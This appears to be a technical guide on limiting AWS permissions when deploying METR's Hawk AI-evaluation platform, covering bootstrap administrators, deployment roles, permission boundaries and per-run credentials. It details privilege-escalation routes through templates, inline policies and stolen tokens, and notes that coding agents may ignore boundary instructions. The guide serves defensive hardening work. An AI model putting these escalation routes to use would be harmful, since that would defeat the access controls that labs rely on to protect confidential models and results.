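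AWS's bootstrap command has an option that lets the administrator replace AdministratorAccess with other policies, and further options that attach a permissions boundary. AWS supplies an example boundary but tells users to adapt it into their own policy for real deployments. AWS says in a support article that the default policy goes against least privilege, and two of its own projects replace it, as its *Deployment roles* and *ADDF built-in security features* explain. The command still succeeds without the replacement option, so the administrator has to know about it and choose suitable policies.

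The administrator must specify the execution role's policies when using the command to let other AWS accounts deploy into the new one. Unfortunately, AWS's example specifies AdministratorAccess.

AWS says that running the bootstrap twice in one account doesn't isolate two teams' permissions unless the administrator can narrow the execution role very precisely. In CDK, the security boundary is the whole account, and AWS advises against using CDK where people or programs that the lab doesn't trust might deploy. A lab that wants to keep an unreleased model's results from the engineers who deploy its test platform would therefore do better to put those results in a separate account.

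### Whether to restrict the bootstrap itself

AWS recommends that account administrators run the bootstrap command with AdministratorAccess. Its Security and Safety Dev Guide, quoted in the reply to Gary, calls the bootstrap a one-time operation and gives two reasons for not restricting it. Administrator rights will still be enough if a later version of the command needs more permissions, and the command creates roles with arbitrary policies anyway, so "there is no real benefit to restricting the permissions".

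The second reason is hard to dispute for deliberate misuse. AWS's list of minimum permissions for the bootstrap covers every action on all resources in five services, including IAM, which controls identities and policies. Anyone with these permissions can create an administrator, so AdministratorAccess gives a malicious person almost nothing extra.

The shorter list does help prevent accidents. It doesn't include permission to delete a database, so its holder can't delete one with a mistyped command, though they could deliberately give themselves that permission first. This protection makes no difference in an empty account, but it matters when someone runs the bootstrap again a year later in an account full of results. AWS's argument is therefore strongest for the first bootstrap and weaker for each later one.

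It also deals only with how much the administrator can do. A lab can separately limit who gets the power, when and for how long, without listing permissions. It might allow two named people to become the bootstrap administrator, require one to approve the other's session, and end each session after a few hours.

Suppose a lab needs full power for eight hours during setup and two hours at each of six upgrades in the first year, or 20 hours in total. A permanent key would be usable for all 8,760 hours of the year, so limiting full power to these sessions cuts the time in which a stolen credential is dangerous by more than 99%. An attacker who controls the administrator's laptop during one of these sessions can still do just as much damage, so the lab should check the log and the list of identities afterwards.

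### Where the division would fall in Hawk's setup

Hawk's deployment doesn't use CDK, so no bootstrap command creates its roles. In METR's guide, the operator signs in to AWS once and then sets up a working platform in an empty account. The first deployment creates roughly 460 resources (462 in an October 2026 preview), including a private network, a cluster of machines, a database and many storage buckets.

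METR's *Deployment* lists nine AWS services in which Pulumi creates resources and states that the identity running Pulumi "needs broad permissions". One of the nine is IAM, and another manages encryption keys. METR doesn't specify the individual permissions, and its prerequisites for a new environment describe the account only as one "with appropriate permissions". An operator who wants to get the platform running quickly will most likely use an administrator account.

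METR's advice on signing in also makes lasting administrator access more likely. It tells operators not to use `aws login`, because its credentials last around 12 hours and may expire during a deployment or before a teardown. It recommends `aws configure`, which people normally use to save a permanent access key on their machine. Yet the same guide also offers single sign-on, which uses temporary credentials too, and METR lists that option first in its instructions for new environments.

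If the operator's session expires during a deployment, the interruption can leave Pulumi's record locked or incomplete, and someone has to repair it before trying again. Since a session lasts 12 hours and a deployment takes 45 minutes, this is a danger mainly when the operator signs in in the morning and deploys in the evening, or when something goes badly wrong. For example, a misconfigured domain name can make the deployment hang for about 75 minutes before it fails. An operator can avoid nearly all of this risk by signing in again just before a deployment or teardown. A permanent key also prevents the interruption, but it keeps working after setup is finished.

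The slowest parts of the setup need few permissions. New AWS accounts have low limits on computing capacity, and approval for an increase can take days. The lab also has to point its domain name at AWS. If it finishes both steps before creating the deployment role, nobody has to hold full power while waiting for AWS.

A lab could divide the work as follows. METR's guide doesn't include the second or last row.

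| Step | Identity |
|---|---|
| Create the state bucket, encryption key and public domain zone | Bootstrap administrator |
| Create the deployment role and its boundary | Bootstrap administrator |
| Run Hawk's preliminary checks and deploy | Deployment role |
| Create the first users | Whoever manages staff accounts |
| Enter the model providers' keys | Proxy administrator |
| Run a first evaluation | Researcher |
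| Withdraw full power from the person who set up the account | A second administrator, or the root user |

METR already partly separates setup from deployment. It keeps the bucket, key and domain zone, which it calls "bootstrap resources", outside Pulumi's control and leaves them in place when an operator tears down a deployment. A lab also has to switch to a different identity when Pulumi takes over. Pulumi can deploy through a role, and the engineering guide of Unkey, a software company that also uses Pulumi, has a section on assuming a role in code.

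Creating the deployment role this early will take some time, because with so many services involved, the first attempts will probably fail for lack of some permission. But if the administrator does the first deployment, nobody will have a pressing reason to switch afterwards to a role that might fail. METR's instructions for updating Hawk are to download the new code and run `pulumi up`, the same command as for the first deployment, so the administrator's credentials will work for the update as well. A trial environment is a better place to find the missing permissions.

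Hawk has its own first-administrator problem inside the application. Its model proxy starts with no provider keys and no proxy administrator, and only a proxy administrator can add keys. To become one, the operator names an administrators' group in the deployment settings, joins it and signs in again. METR accepts short-lived membership as an alternative to a separate administrator identity, so the operator can leave the group once the keys are in place. Anyone who can change the deployment settings could later name a different group, including one they already belong to. Holders of the deployment role can therefore influence who controls the provider keys, even if the proxy doesn't appear in the role's policy.

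### Why full power comes back

A lab may need to repeat the bootstrap when the template changes. AWS's bootstrap template has reached version 32, and AWS recommends updating to new versions. Each update requires running the bootstrap command again with permission to edit roles. At least eight of the versions changed what the deploy role may do. Some changes made the roles narrower. Version 2, for instance, divided one publishing role into separate roles for files and images. A lab that never reruns the bootstrap gets neither the narrower roles nor the added permissions.

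The latest version replaced many individual permissions on the deploy role with a ready-made AWS policy for reading CloudFormation's settings. AWS can change what such a policy allows, as it accidentally did in 2021 with the policy for its support service.

Repeating the bootstrap can also undo a lab's own restrictions. If an administrator put a boundary into a customised template, a colleague who later runs the command with AWS's default template may overwrite it. The administrator can prevent this with an AWS setting that gives the customised template a different variant name, so that the command will not replace it with the default.

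Hawk's releases also add new requirements. According to METR's *Upgrading Hawk*, version 5.0.0 adds a repository for container images to deployments that previously did not need it. A deployment role can create this repository if its permissions cover every name beginning with the environment's prefix, but not if they cover only a fixed list of repositories. On some deployments, the release also installs a program on most of the machines that host one type of sandbox. The program runs as root, with wide control over the machine, and the identity that deploys Hawk must be able to install it. In an earlier release, 4.4.0, cluster-wide rules that had only issued warnings began to block programs.

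Whether an upgrade works may depend on which identity carried out earlier ones. Before installing Hawk 4.4.0, operators have to check that a single database role owns four functions. If the owner of one function can't run another that it relies on, Hawk can't save evaluation results after the upgrade. METR notes that one role will own all four if it made every earlier change to the database. A lab that sometimes upgrades with an administrator's database login and sometimes with a narrower one could split ownership of the functions without noticing.

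METR tells operators to run a preview before each upgrade that lists the changes without making them. A lab could use this preview to check whether the deployment role has enough permissions. If it doesn't, the lab can either widen the role permanently or bring back the bootstrap administrator for that one change. Bringing back the administrator is better for a one-time change, such as enabling a feature for the whole account. Widening the role is better if every later release will need the same permission, because using the administrator each time would make full power routine again.

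Hawk can already require stronger credentials for one change, which is editing the policy of the bucket that holds exchanges with models. Operators can restrict that bucket to a short list of emergency identities. After that, only someone deploying with one of those identities can change the policy.

Rebuilding is riskier than upgrading because it involves deletion. If someone deletes the resources that CDK's bootstrap created, automated deployments stop working. AWS says there is no general way to recover and recommends protecting the resources against deletion from the start. Tearing down Hawk leaves its protected repositories of task images in place, with policies that still admit certain roles by name. Once those roles are gone, anyone who can create a role with one of those names can gain access to the repositories. METR therefore advises deleting the repositories at the same time as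 the deployment, which requires root or an emergency identity.

Each new account also needs a bootstrap. CDK requires one for every combination of account and region, so a lab with three accounts in two regions has to do it six times. AWS has tools that apply the same template to many accounts at once, so the lab doesn't need a different person with full power in each account. But the identity that operates such a tool has great power in all of them.

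### Issuing roles on request

Many requests for administrator access come from people who need only one more role. For example, a team writes new tests and wants an automated workflow to publish them to the platform. If only the bootstrap administrator can create roles, the lab has to restore full administrator access for a small task, or the team uses an existing role with more permissions than it needs.

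A role-issuing service handles these requests without giving anyone full power. Morris, Fotouhi and colleagues describe one for organisations that deploy from GitHub in *Provision least-privilege IAM roles by deploying a role vending machine solution*. They built it because developers sometimes neglect to narrow the broad permissions they grant while troubleshooting, and a security engineer may never have reviewed them.

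A developer who wants a role writes a short piece of code that specifies the AWS account, the GitHub repository that will use the role and the permissions it needs. The lab can require a security engineer to approve the request. The service then enters that account through a role made for this purpose and creates the requested role. Only workflows from the main branch of the specified repository can use the new role, so if the lab requires reviews for changes to main, an engineer can't get the role's permissions with unreviewed code.

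By default, the service also creates a read-only version of each role for workflows that only preview changes. Both versions include AWS's general read-only policy, which saves developers from discovering dozens of missing permissions one at a time. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that this policy may be too broad for some organisations. It is probably too broad for an AI safety lab, because reading a confidential transcript or an unpublished task can do as much harm as changing it. The service lets the lab remove the policy.

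The service can't create its own first roles, so it also needs a first administrator to set it up by hand and install a role-creating role in every account it will serve. After that, the lab needs its bootstrap administrator much less often, but whoever controls the service's code can create roles in all those accounts. Morris and colleagues advise requiring approval for every change to that code and using boundaries or organisation-wide rules to stop most other identities from creating roles. They also warn that developers who find the service difficult may try to get roles another way, and that people will copy existing requests, so the early ones need to be good examples.

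A lab with one account and four roles would spend more effort maintaining such a service than it saved. The service makes more sense for a lab with a dozen projects that each publish from their own repository, because every new project would otherwise need an administrator. It wouldn't help with a change like the root program in Hawk 5.0.0, which needs a more powerful deployment role rather than another narrow one.

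## The deployment role and how it can exceed its limits

A lab that has withdrawn its bootstrap administrator still needs a deployment role that can create and change almost everything on its platform. By default, CDK uses an execution role with full administrator rights, so a lab that wants a narrower role must work out which permissions deployment needs. AWS has published a detailed example of this for a sample platform, Autonomous Background Coding Agents. According to AWS, users submit coding tasks, and agents then copy the code repository, write code, run tests and open a request for review without human involvement. An evaluation platform has many of the same parts because it also runs agents in isolated environments and needs networks, databases, logs and secrets.

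In the sample, three far narrower policies replace AdministratorAccess on the execution role, but they still leave a way to regain full access.

### From administrator rights to three policies

AWS first reviewed the code that describes the platform to work out which permissions it needed. It then tested those permissions in a live account by creating the platform, updating it, running a task and destroying everything. In the CloudTrail logs, AWS found 36 actions that it had missed in the code review, and it went through seven rounds of deployment before reaching the published policies.

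The review missed so much because CloudFormation turns one instruction into many requests. When a developer asks for a database table, CloudFormation also reads and sets the table's properties. The finished policies include permission to check whether a table sends its changes to a streaming service, which few developers would think to request. AWS notes in its general CDK guidance that the permissions a deployment needs also depend on the current state of the infrastructure, so a test that creates, updates and destroys the platform once can't reveal all of them.

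AWS used three policies because a single policy can't exceed 6,144 characters. One covers networks and roles, another covers databases, programs and secrets, and the third covers models, logs and deployment files. All three apply to the role at once, so the split doesn't reduce its permissions.

Operators also have to update the policies as the platform changes. A decision record for the project, *ADR-002* (2026), explains that an update fails about 15 minutes in if it adds a type of resource, such as a message queue, that the operator's older policies don't cover. The operator gets no earlier warning, and CloudFormation then has to reverse a half-finished change. The project decided to turn the policies into tested code with version numbers, so that operators can see when they need to repeat the bootstrap. It also planned to check for missing permissions when developers generate a template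 and again just before deployment. A planned fingerprint of the policies would reveal manual changes, but the plan includes no check for permissions that the platform no longer uses.

### Permissions that still cover the whole account

The sample limits most permissions for tables, programs and secrets to those whose names begin with the platform's prefix. Many other permissions apply to every resource in the account, and AWS lists the reasons for each service.

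| Reason for covering everything | Example |
|---|---|
| AWS offers no way to limit the action to one resource | Firewall rules for looking up internet addresses |
| The resource has no identifier until the deployment creates it | Networks and groups of logs |
| The setting belongs to the whole account | Whether AWS records calls to the models it hosts |
| CloudFormation uses internal action names that differ from the public ones | The service that runs the agents |

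In the last case, AWS allows every action on every resource in the service, because deployments wouldn't be reliable with a list of only the public action names.

These permissions matter most if the platform shares an account with something else. The role can perform 48 networking actions on any network in the account, so a mistaken deployment could open another platform's sandbox to the internet or stop the recording of its traffic. The role can also switch off the account's record of model calls, which investigators might need after an incident. Its decryption permission applies to every encryption key, but it can only read files in the buckets that CDK uses for deployments, which limits the risk.

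AWS suggests tightening some of these permissions after the first deployment. By then the network exists, so its identifier can replace the wildcard, and a condition can limit encryption actions to the one key that CDK uses. Neither method works for settings that apply to the whole account. A lab can protect those settings from its deployments by putting the platform in a separate account or by denying the deployment role the actions that change them.

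### How a template could create an administrator

The sample's template creates 16 or 17 roles for the platform's own programs, so the deployment role needs permission to create roles. AWS limits this to roles and policies whose names start with "backgroundagent-dev-". The deployment role can attach policies to these roles, write policies directly into them and pass the roles to nine AWS services. Passing a role means telling a service to run something with that role's permissions.

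With CDK's default role, an engineer who can start deployments can use a template to become an administrator. The three policies still allow this. The engineer adds a role to the template, gives it a name with the right prefix and attaches AdministratorAccess. The engineer also adds a small program that uses this role and runs on Lambda, one of the nine services. CloudFormation creates both. When the program runs, it can do anything in the account, including making the engineer a permanent administrator.

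None of this violates the three policies. The prefix restricts which roles the deployment role can create, but not what those roles can do. A role named "backgroundagent-dev-helper" can delete every database in the account if its policy allows it.

Removing the permission to pass roles wouldn't solve the problem, because whoever creates a role also decides who can assume it. The engineer could skip the program and write a trust policy that lets them assume the role directly. AWS's *IAM Permissions*, a guide for a tool that deploys agents through CDK, describes this version as "a well-known CDK privilege escalation pattern".

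An administrator who examines only the deployment role could easily overlook how it can exceed its limits. The role can't widen its own permissions, because its name and the names of its three policies lack the prefix that would let it change them. It gains power only through a second role, which doesn't exist yet when the administrator looks.

Anyone who can change the code that an automated pipeline deploys has the same opportunity as the engineer in this example, and so does the maintainer of a library that adds its own resources to the template. Coding agents may also write templates. *ADR-002* expects them to, and lists as a benefit that they can update the deployment policies themselves when they add new types of resource. An agent's change to those policies has no effect until someone repeats the bootstrap, so the lab has a chance to read it first.

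The sample's trust policy offers another route that doesn't need a template. It lets CloudFormation assume the deployment role, but a second rule also admits any identity in the account that has permission to assume the role and supplies a certain identifier. The identifier isn't secret, because it is CDK's published default. CloudFormation needs only the first rule, so a lab that copies the sample should leave out the second.

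### Why a list of attachable policies is not enough

AWS recommends limiting which policies the deployment role can attach to other roles, but only as a later step in tightening permissions. To write the list of allowed policies, someone has to generate the template and find every ready-made policy that CDK attaches. The limit would stop the engineer from attaching AdministratorAccess, but not from getting the same permissions in other ways.

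The simplest way for the role to exceed its limits is through an inline policy, which is written into a single role and has no identifier, so a rule about the identifiers of attachable policies doesn't apply to it. The sample lets the deployment role write inline policies on any role with the prefix, and the engineer could write one that allows every action. A lab can't easily remove this permission, because CDK normally uses inline policies to give each program its narrow permissions.

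The engineer could also add a new version to a policy that a role already has. A policy can have several versions, but only one is in force at a time, and the request that creates a version can put it in force immediately. According to AWS's documentation, administrators can set a condition on attaching a policy that refers to the policy's identifier, but conditions on creating a policy or a new version can refer only to tags, which are labels that people put on resources. Administrators can't set a condition based on what the policy allows.

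| How the engineer gives a role full permissions | Effect of limiting attachable policies | Effect of a compulsory boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Attaches AdministratorAccess | Prevents it | Caps the role |
| Writes an inline policy | None | Caps the role |
| Writes a new policy and attaches it | Prevents it only if the list excludes the engineer's own policies | Caps the role |
| Adds a broader version to an attached policy | None | Caps the role |

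An example in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* has the third weakness. It lets a user create roles whose names match one pattern, create policies whose names match another, and attach only policies matching the second pattern to those roles. This prevents the user from attaching AdministratorAccess, but the user can write a policy that allows everything, give it a matching name and attach that instead. The example may be adequate for a trusted person who wants the AWS console to create a role automatically, but it wouldn't contain someone trying to gain more power.

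### The boundary as an intersection

A permissions boundary solves this problem because it caps the role however the engineer writes the role's policies.

Let *P* be the set of actions that a role's own policies allow and *B* the set that its boundary allows. The role can perform only the actions in both sets, written *P ∩ B*, unless some policy denies them. Suppose a lab's scoring program has a role with these permissions:

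- *P* = {read transcripts, write scores, delete scores}
- *B* = {read transcripts, write scores, read performance figures}
- *P ∩ B* = {read transcripts, write scores}

The program can't delete scores, because the boundary leaves that out. It can't read performance figures either, because although the boundary permits this, a boundary grants nothing and no other policy allows it. If someone replaces the role's policies with AdministratorAccess, *P* contains every action in AWS. The intersection of *P* and *B* is then *B*, so the role gains only the ability to read performance figures.

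AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives an example in which the boundary and the policy have no permissions in common. An employee named Shirley has a boundary that allows three services and a policy that allows only creating users, which belongs to a fourth service, so Shirley can't do anything.

### Keeping the boundary in place

The cap fails if the deployment role can create a role without one. The AgentCore guide, *IAM Permissions*, closes the gap by adding three denials to the deployment role:

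- It can't create a role unless the role carries the specified boundary.
- It can't remove a role's boundary or exchange it for another.
- It can't edit or delete the policy that defines the boundary.

Without the second denial, the engineer could create a role with the boundary attached and then remove the boundary. Without the third, the engineer could leave the boundary attached and rewrite it to allow everything. In the coding-agent sample, if a lab gave the boundary a name with the platform's prefix, the existing policies would let the deployment role create new versions of it, so only the third denial would protect it. A name outside the prefix would add a second protection.

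The same limits have to apply to the roles that the deployment role creates. Otherwise a new role could stay within its own boundary and still create an administrator role that has no boundary. The AgentCore guide prevents this with a boundary that doesn't let new roles manage identities. It allows them to call models, write logs and performance data, and obtain certain identity tokens. AWS's *Secure CDK deployments with IAM permission boundaries* instead puts the three denials into the boundary, so every new role gets them along with the cap.

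That guide also tests the arrangement, using a boundary that allows everything except the three forbidden changes and any use of AWS Config, a service that checks an account against rules. Before the boundary was in place, a template that added a Config rule deployed successfully. With the boundary on the execution role, the same template failed. The next template tried to create a program that would add the rule using its own role, but it failed because the new role had no boundary. In the last test, a CDK setting added the boundary to every new role. CloudFormation could then create the role, but the program still couldn't add the Config rule. This shows that the boundary limits even a role that the deployer has created and given permission to use Config.

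The tests didn't cover roles that existed before the boundary. The example boundary controls role creation, but it doesn't stop the deployment role from editing an older role that has no boundary. If the account still contains an unused administrator role, a template could change who may assume it. The example in *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* handles existing identities better. In it, an administrator lets an employee, Zhang, create users, but Zhang can change a user's policies only if that user already has the boundary. According to AWS's list of conditions, the same restriction can apply when someone attaches a policy to a role.

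The prefix in the coding-agent sample would protect a lab from most old roles, since the deployment role can edit and pass only roles with that prefix. But the 16 or 17 roles from earlier deployments have the prefix and no boundary. The sample doesn't give the deployment role permission to add a boundary, so an administrator would have to attach it to each of those roles before relying on it.

Compulsory boundaries also break tools that don't attach them to the roles they create. The AgentCore tool's CDK components didn't attach one, so every deployment that needed a new role would have failed under the first denial. tejaskash (2026) therefore marked the denials as a recommended future configuration in *docs*, the GitHub change that introduced the guide. A reviewer commented that "we really do require some crazy permissions atm".

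Hawk's operators can already set a boundary on the roles that Hawk creates, but they would need to do so before adding the denials to the deployment role. Coding agents can cause the same failures when they write infrastructure code. AWS re:Post's *how to guide ai agents to use your iam permission boundaries* suggests giving agents a file of instructions to add the organisation's boundary to each role. This saves debugging time, but the lab still needs the denials, since an agent may ignore the file.

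### A list of permissions or a boundary

AWS gives inconsistent advice on how broad deployment permissions should be. Its CDK guidance recommends against listing every permission a deployment needs, because the list is hard to complete, may be too long for a policy and stops work if something is missing. It recommends letting developers do everything except tamper with the controls, and enforcing this with permissions boundaries or organisation-wide rules. However, the AgentCore documentation recommends custom least-privilege policies for production and broad deployment permissions only for development and testing.

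A lab can get most of the benefit of having both a boundary and policies by starting with the boundary. The three policies in the coding-agent sample took seven rounds of deployment. They prevent accidents, such as a faulty template deleting another project's database, but without a boundary they give little protection against deliberate misuse of a template. A boundary with the three denials is much shorter and also stops deliberate misuse.

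However, AWS's preferred boundary allows every action it doesn't explicitly deny. This suits a company that mainly wants to protect its logs and compliance rules from tampering, but an AI safety lab's boundary would also have to forbid reading confidential transcripts. A safer boundary allows only the services the platform uses and denies access to the lab's most sensitive buckets and secrets. It is still far easier to write than a complete list of allowed actions.

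### What a boundary does not cover

Anyone who controls the template can still use every permission the boundary allows. Zhang can't read files in S3 but can create a user who can, and AWS acknowledges that the administrator has in effect trusted Zhang with those files.

If all of an evaluation platform's roles share one boundary, the boundary has to allow everything that any of the platform's programs needs. The API server has to read transcripts, the token broker has to read the key to private code, and the proxy has to read the providers' keys. An engineer who controls the template could therefore create a role with all three permissions without exceeding the boundary. A lab can reduce this risk by giving each part of the platform a separate deployment role and boundary. The engineers who deploy the proxy then could not create a role that reads transcripts. Separate roles take more work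 to maintain, and a small lab may decide that it has to trust the few people who can deploy.

The boundary also doesn't limit some permissions granted by a resource's own policy. In an AWS example, the boundary for a user named Nikhil doesn't mention Secrets Manager, the service that stores passwords and keys, but Nikhil can still read a secret if the secret's policy grants access. For roles, the boundary limits a grant to the role as a whole, but not a grant to one particular session of the role. An explicit denial in the boundary always applies, so a lab should deny access to its most sensitive secrets there rather than just omit them.

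*Secure CDK deployments with IAM permission boundaries* suggests looser boundaries for development, where engineers need to investigate problems, and stricter ones for production. Before loosening a boundary, a lab should check what its development environments can reach. In Hawk, development environments use staging's secrets, so a loose boundary there could expose those secrets.

### Organisation-wide denials and reviewed templates

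An administrator of an AWS account can change the policies that a boundary depends on. An organisation with several accounts can set service control policies above all of them. These limit every identity in an account, including its administrators, who can't edit them from inside the account. If *O* is the set of actions that these policies allow, a role can perform only the actions in *P ∩ B ∩ O*.

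These rules are useful for the few things that should never happen in an account. A lab could forbid anyone to switch off CloudTrail or to create a role without a boundary. Both rules would still apply to an engineer who found a way to become an administrator of the account. Rules of this kind don't apply to the organisation's management account, so the lab shouldn't run evaluations there. A lab with a single standalone account can't use them.

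A drawback of requiring a permissions boundary on every role is that the rule affects every tool in the account. SageMaker Unified Studio, an AWS service for data and AI projects, creates three roles for each new project. Until June 2026, administrators couldn't specify a boundary for these roles, so an organisation that required boundaries on all roles had to change its rules before it could use the service. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker adds permissions boundaries for SCP compliance* (2026), an administrator can now set the boundary once, and the service adds it to all three roles in each new project.

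Caps don't prevent mistakes that fall within the boundary, which may include a template that deletes last year's results. Requiring a colleague to approve each change to the template can prevent such mistakes, and it means that no one person can control what the deployment role does. The role-issuing service that Morris and colleagues describe relies on the same protection.

Review works only if every deployment has to go through it. Engineers who can assume the deployment role from their own machines can skip review. Reviewers also need to see the generated template, because a single line of CDK code or an update to an outside library can add several roles that don't appear in the developer's code. The coding-agent sample alone has more than a dozen roles, so a tired reviewer could miss a dangerous policy. An automated check can reject templates that contain a role without a permissions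 boundary, leaving people to judge whether the change makes sense.

### Why no tool can check everything

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible access control system, whether the system's roles and policies could ever let a given engineer obtain a given permission.

The Harrison–Ruzzo–Ullman model represents a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that thing. The system's rules are commands that check for certain rights and, if those are present, add or remove rights or create or delete rows and columns. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it into a cell that didn't contain it before.

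The proof shows that such a table can imitate any computer. The cells hold the computer's memory, the commands carry out its steps, and new rows add memory as needed. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman arranged the commands so that a particular right leaks exactly when the imitated computation finishes. A program that could detect every possible leak could therefore determine whether any given computation will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

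The theorem rules out a single method that works for every system, but it may still be possible to prove a particular system safe. The proof also assumes that the system can keep growing. If users can't create anything new, a program can in principle check every possible state of the table, though the number of states grows quickly. AWS limits how many roles an account can have, so a real account is closer to this case, but it still has far too many states to check.

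Simpler rules make the question much easier to answer. In the take-grant model, which Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder introduced in the same year, someone with a *take* right over another identity can copy any right that identity holds, and someone with a *grant* right over it can give it any right they hold. Users can also create new identities and give up rights. If every identity can act and will cooperate, one can obtain a right exactly when a chain of take and grant links, followed in either direction, connects it to an identity that already has that right. A program can check this in time proportional to the size of the system.

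Suppose an engineer can take on a publishing role, and the publishing role can take on a role that deletes results. Both links are take rights, so the model correctly predicts that the engineer can delete results. But the model doesn't describe the coding-agent sample well, because its users can only grant rights they hold. The sample's deployment role can't read a lab's results bucket, but it can create a role with permission to read it.

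A boundary makes a simple proof possible, even though the general question has no answer. The proof assumes that the deployment role can only edit or use roles that carry the boundary, that every role it creates must carry the boundary, and that neither the deployment role nor those roles can remove or edit the boundary. The first new role is then inside the boundary, as is any role it creates, and so on, however many roles a template creates and in whatever order. Their own policies therefore can't take them beyond the boundary. The proof doesn't cover grants from resources, which the lab has to check separately.

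IAM Access Analyzer can check whether outsiders have access to certain types of resource, including storage buckets, roles and encryption keys, as AWS's *what is access analyzer* explains. This would catch a results bucket accidentally opened to another company, but not the engineer with the template, who is inside the account and hasn't created the dangerous role yet. To cover that case, a lab could check daily that every role with the platform's prefix carries the boundary, and that only the intended administrators can change it.

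## Limited identities for researchers and runs

A permissions boundary that covers a whole platform has to allow everything that any program on it needs. Tighter limits have to come from *working identities*, the limited identities that researchers use for daily work or that a single run uses while it executes. A researcher may need dozens of models and repositories over a year, while one evaluation might need two models, one repository and one results folder. If the run receives all of the researcher's permissions, it won't need most of them, and it may be running strangers' code, which could misuse the extra permissions.

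Hawk narrows access in several steps between the researcher's sign-in and the run. Some steps are optional, so two labs using Hawk can have quite different protection.

### Groups in the sign-in token

METR controls researchers' access through two kinds of group. Model groups cover models and the results produced with them, while code groups cover code and the runs that used it. A researcher needs both to read a transcript of a secret model attempting a private task. The lab's identity provider writes these memberships into the sign-in token. Tokens can also list permissions that the program signing in requested for itself. Some providers grant these to anyone, so the only permission Hawk accepts from that list is access to public models.

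Version 4.0.0 let labs split a model group into separate rights to read results, edit results and call the model. Before that, according to METR's upgrade notes, anyone allowed to edit results could also call models and launch runs. An analyst who corrects scores no longer needs the right to spend the lab's credits. Plain group membership still gives all three rights, so a lab that keeps its old groups doesn't benefit from the change.

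Since version 4.0.0, the model proxy has checked the groups for the model being called and for other models in the request, such as fallbacks. Without the check on other models, task code could request a permitted model and list a forbidden one as its fallback.

Group memberships usually don't expire, so if a researcher leaves a project and nobody updates the group, each new sign-in token will still list it. Short-lived tokens limit what a thief can do with a stolen copy, but they don't remove excess permissions. An operator can also let named GitHub workflows call models. These workflows aren't in the staff list and get their groups from the deployment's settings, so a review of the identity provider would miss them.

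### Cloud credentials for one run

Hawk's token broker uses a session policy to limit each runner's storage credentials to its own run's folder. Two runs can therefore use the same role without being able to open each other's folders. METR notes that AWS enforces this separation, so it doesn't depend only on checks in Hawk's code.

The broker still has to decide who may have credentials for which run, and it can require two proofs:

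- The user's access token proves permission. It shows that the person's groups allow what the runner is asking for.
- The job token proves identity. Kubernetes, the software that places programs on the lab's machines, issues it to one runner and keeps replacing it. It shows which run is making the request.

Suppose a researcher launches two runs, one that tests a secret model's hacking skills and one that grades essays. The essay run installs a package that someone has tampered with. The package's code finds the researcher's access token in the runner, sends it to the broker and requests credentials for the hacking run. The access token passes the check because the researcher is allowed to use both runs. If the broker requires only that token, the code can read and change the secret model's results. If the broker also requires a job token, the request fails, because the essay runner only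 has a job token for the essay run.

Hawk doesn't fully enforce the job token by default. If the token is missing, invalid or from the wrong run, the broker logs a warning and may still issue the credentials, but only to a user who is allowed to edit results and call models in every group that the run's results require. The default therefore gives the least protection to the people whose tokens are most useful to an attacker, such as a senior researcher who belongs to every group.

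According to METR, the warning about a token from the wrong run is the only one that is never harmless. Hawk can raise an alarm the first time this happens, but the operator has to turn on production alarms and somebody has to subscribe to them. A single setting makes the job token compulsory. Every request that now causes a warning would then fail, so METR advises operators to look at the warnings first.

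### One repository for one hour

Labs often keep their test tasks in private GitHub repositories, and the runner has to download them. If a deployment has no GitHub App, Hawk gives all its runners the same long-lived credential, which task code could copy and use after the run. With an App, the runner requests a token from the broker when it needs a private repository. The token can only read the contents of that repository and expires after an hour. The broker always requires the job token for these requests, whatever the operator has chosen for cloud credentials.

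The broker issues a token only if the lab has installed the App on the repository. If a code-access rule restricts the repository, the run must also have declared it at launch, when Hawk checks that the researcher is allowed to use it. This stops a permitted package from pulling in a restricted one that the run didn't declare.

A run can read any repository that has the App installed and no rule restricting access. Suppose a lab installs the App on 200 private repositories and writes rules for 15 of them. Anyone who can launch a run can read the other 185, one token at a time. Restricting each token to a single repository limits what someone can read with a stolen token, but the researcher's own code can still request a token for each repository in turn. The lab can limit this access by installing the App on fewer repositories, or by adding a catch-all rule that requires group membership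 for every repository without its own rule.

The token lifetimes also add up. The broker checks job tokens offline, so a stolen copy works until it expires, up to an hour after Kubernetes issued it. A thief who uses it in the last minute to get a repository token can read that repository for almost another hour.

Runs also need a token to download public repositories, because GitHub limits anonymous downloads and launching hundreds of runs can exhaust the limit. Many runs share one token for these downloads, and it can't read private code. But anyone who holds a GitHub token of this kind can revoke it, so one hostile run could make other runs' public downloads fail for up to five minutes. The broker avoids this problem for private repositories by never giving the same token to two requests.

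### When an administrator launches an ordinary evaluation

Besides the proxy administrators, Hawk has administrators who have power over other people's runs and scores and write the rules for code access. Nobody holds this second role until an operator chooses which group, or which marker in the sign-in token, grants it.

Suppose a Hawk administrator tests a new coding task by launching it with *user credentials*, the mode in which the runner receives the launcher's access token. The task only needs to call one model and write one set of logs. One of its packages contains hostile code, which the runner executes. The code reads the token and uses it to send the API server a request to change the scores in a colleague's run. The server normally lets only a run's owner do this, but it skips the ownership check because the token lists the administrators' group.

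Hawk logs this as an administrator's override, with the administrator as the actor and the colleague as the owner. The log correctly identifies whose token made the request, but an investigator who didn't know about the package would probably suspect the administrator.

Administrator status doesn't bypass the checks on model groups or named code groups, so code running with an administrator's token doesn't gain access to a secret model that the administrator can't use. Permanent erasure is available only if an operator has turned on two settings that are off by default. The token would be more dangerous if the same person were also a proxy administrator, because the code could probably also change model settings and provider keys.

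METR suggests either separate identities for daily and administrative work or short-lived administrator membership. With separate identities, the token used for research never contains the administrators' group, so evaluations launched with it can't inherit that membership. The drawback is that administrators have to protect a second account and switch to it for administrative tasks. If the daily identity can't do something they need every day, they may stay signed in with the stronger one, as GOV.UK's developers did when the read-only role lacked a tool they needed.

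Short-lived membership in an administrator group needs only one account, but any run launched during the membership receives a token with administrator rights. Administrators should therefore leave the group and sign in again before they launch anything. They should also be careful in the web browser, because Hawk's viewer has a tab for managing the proxy, and METR warns that a malicious script running in the viewer could act as the signed-in administrator.

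### What restricted credentials change

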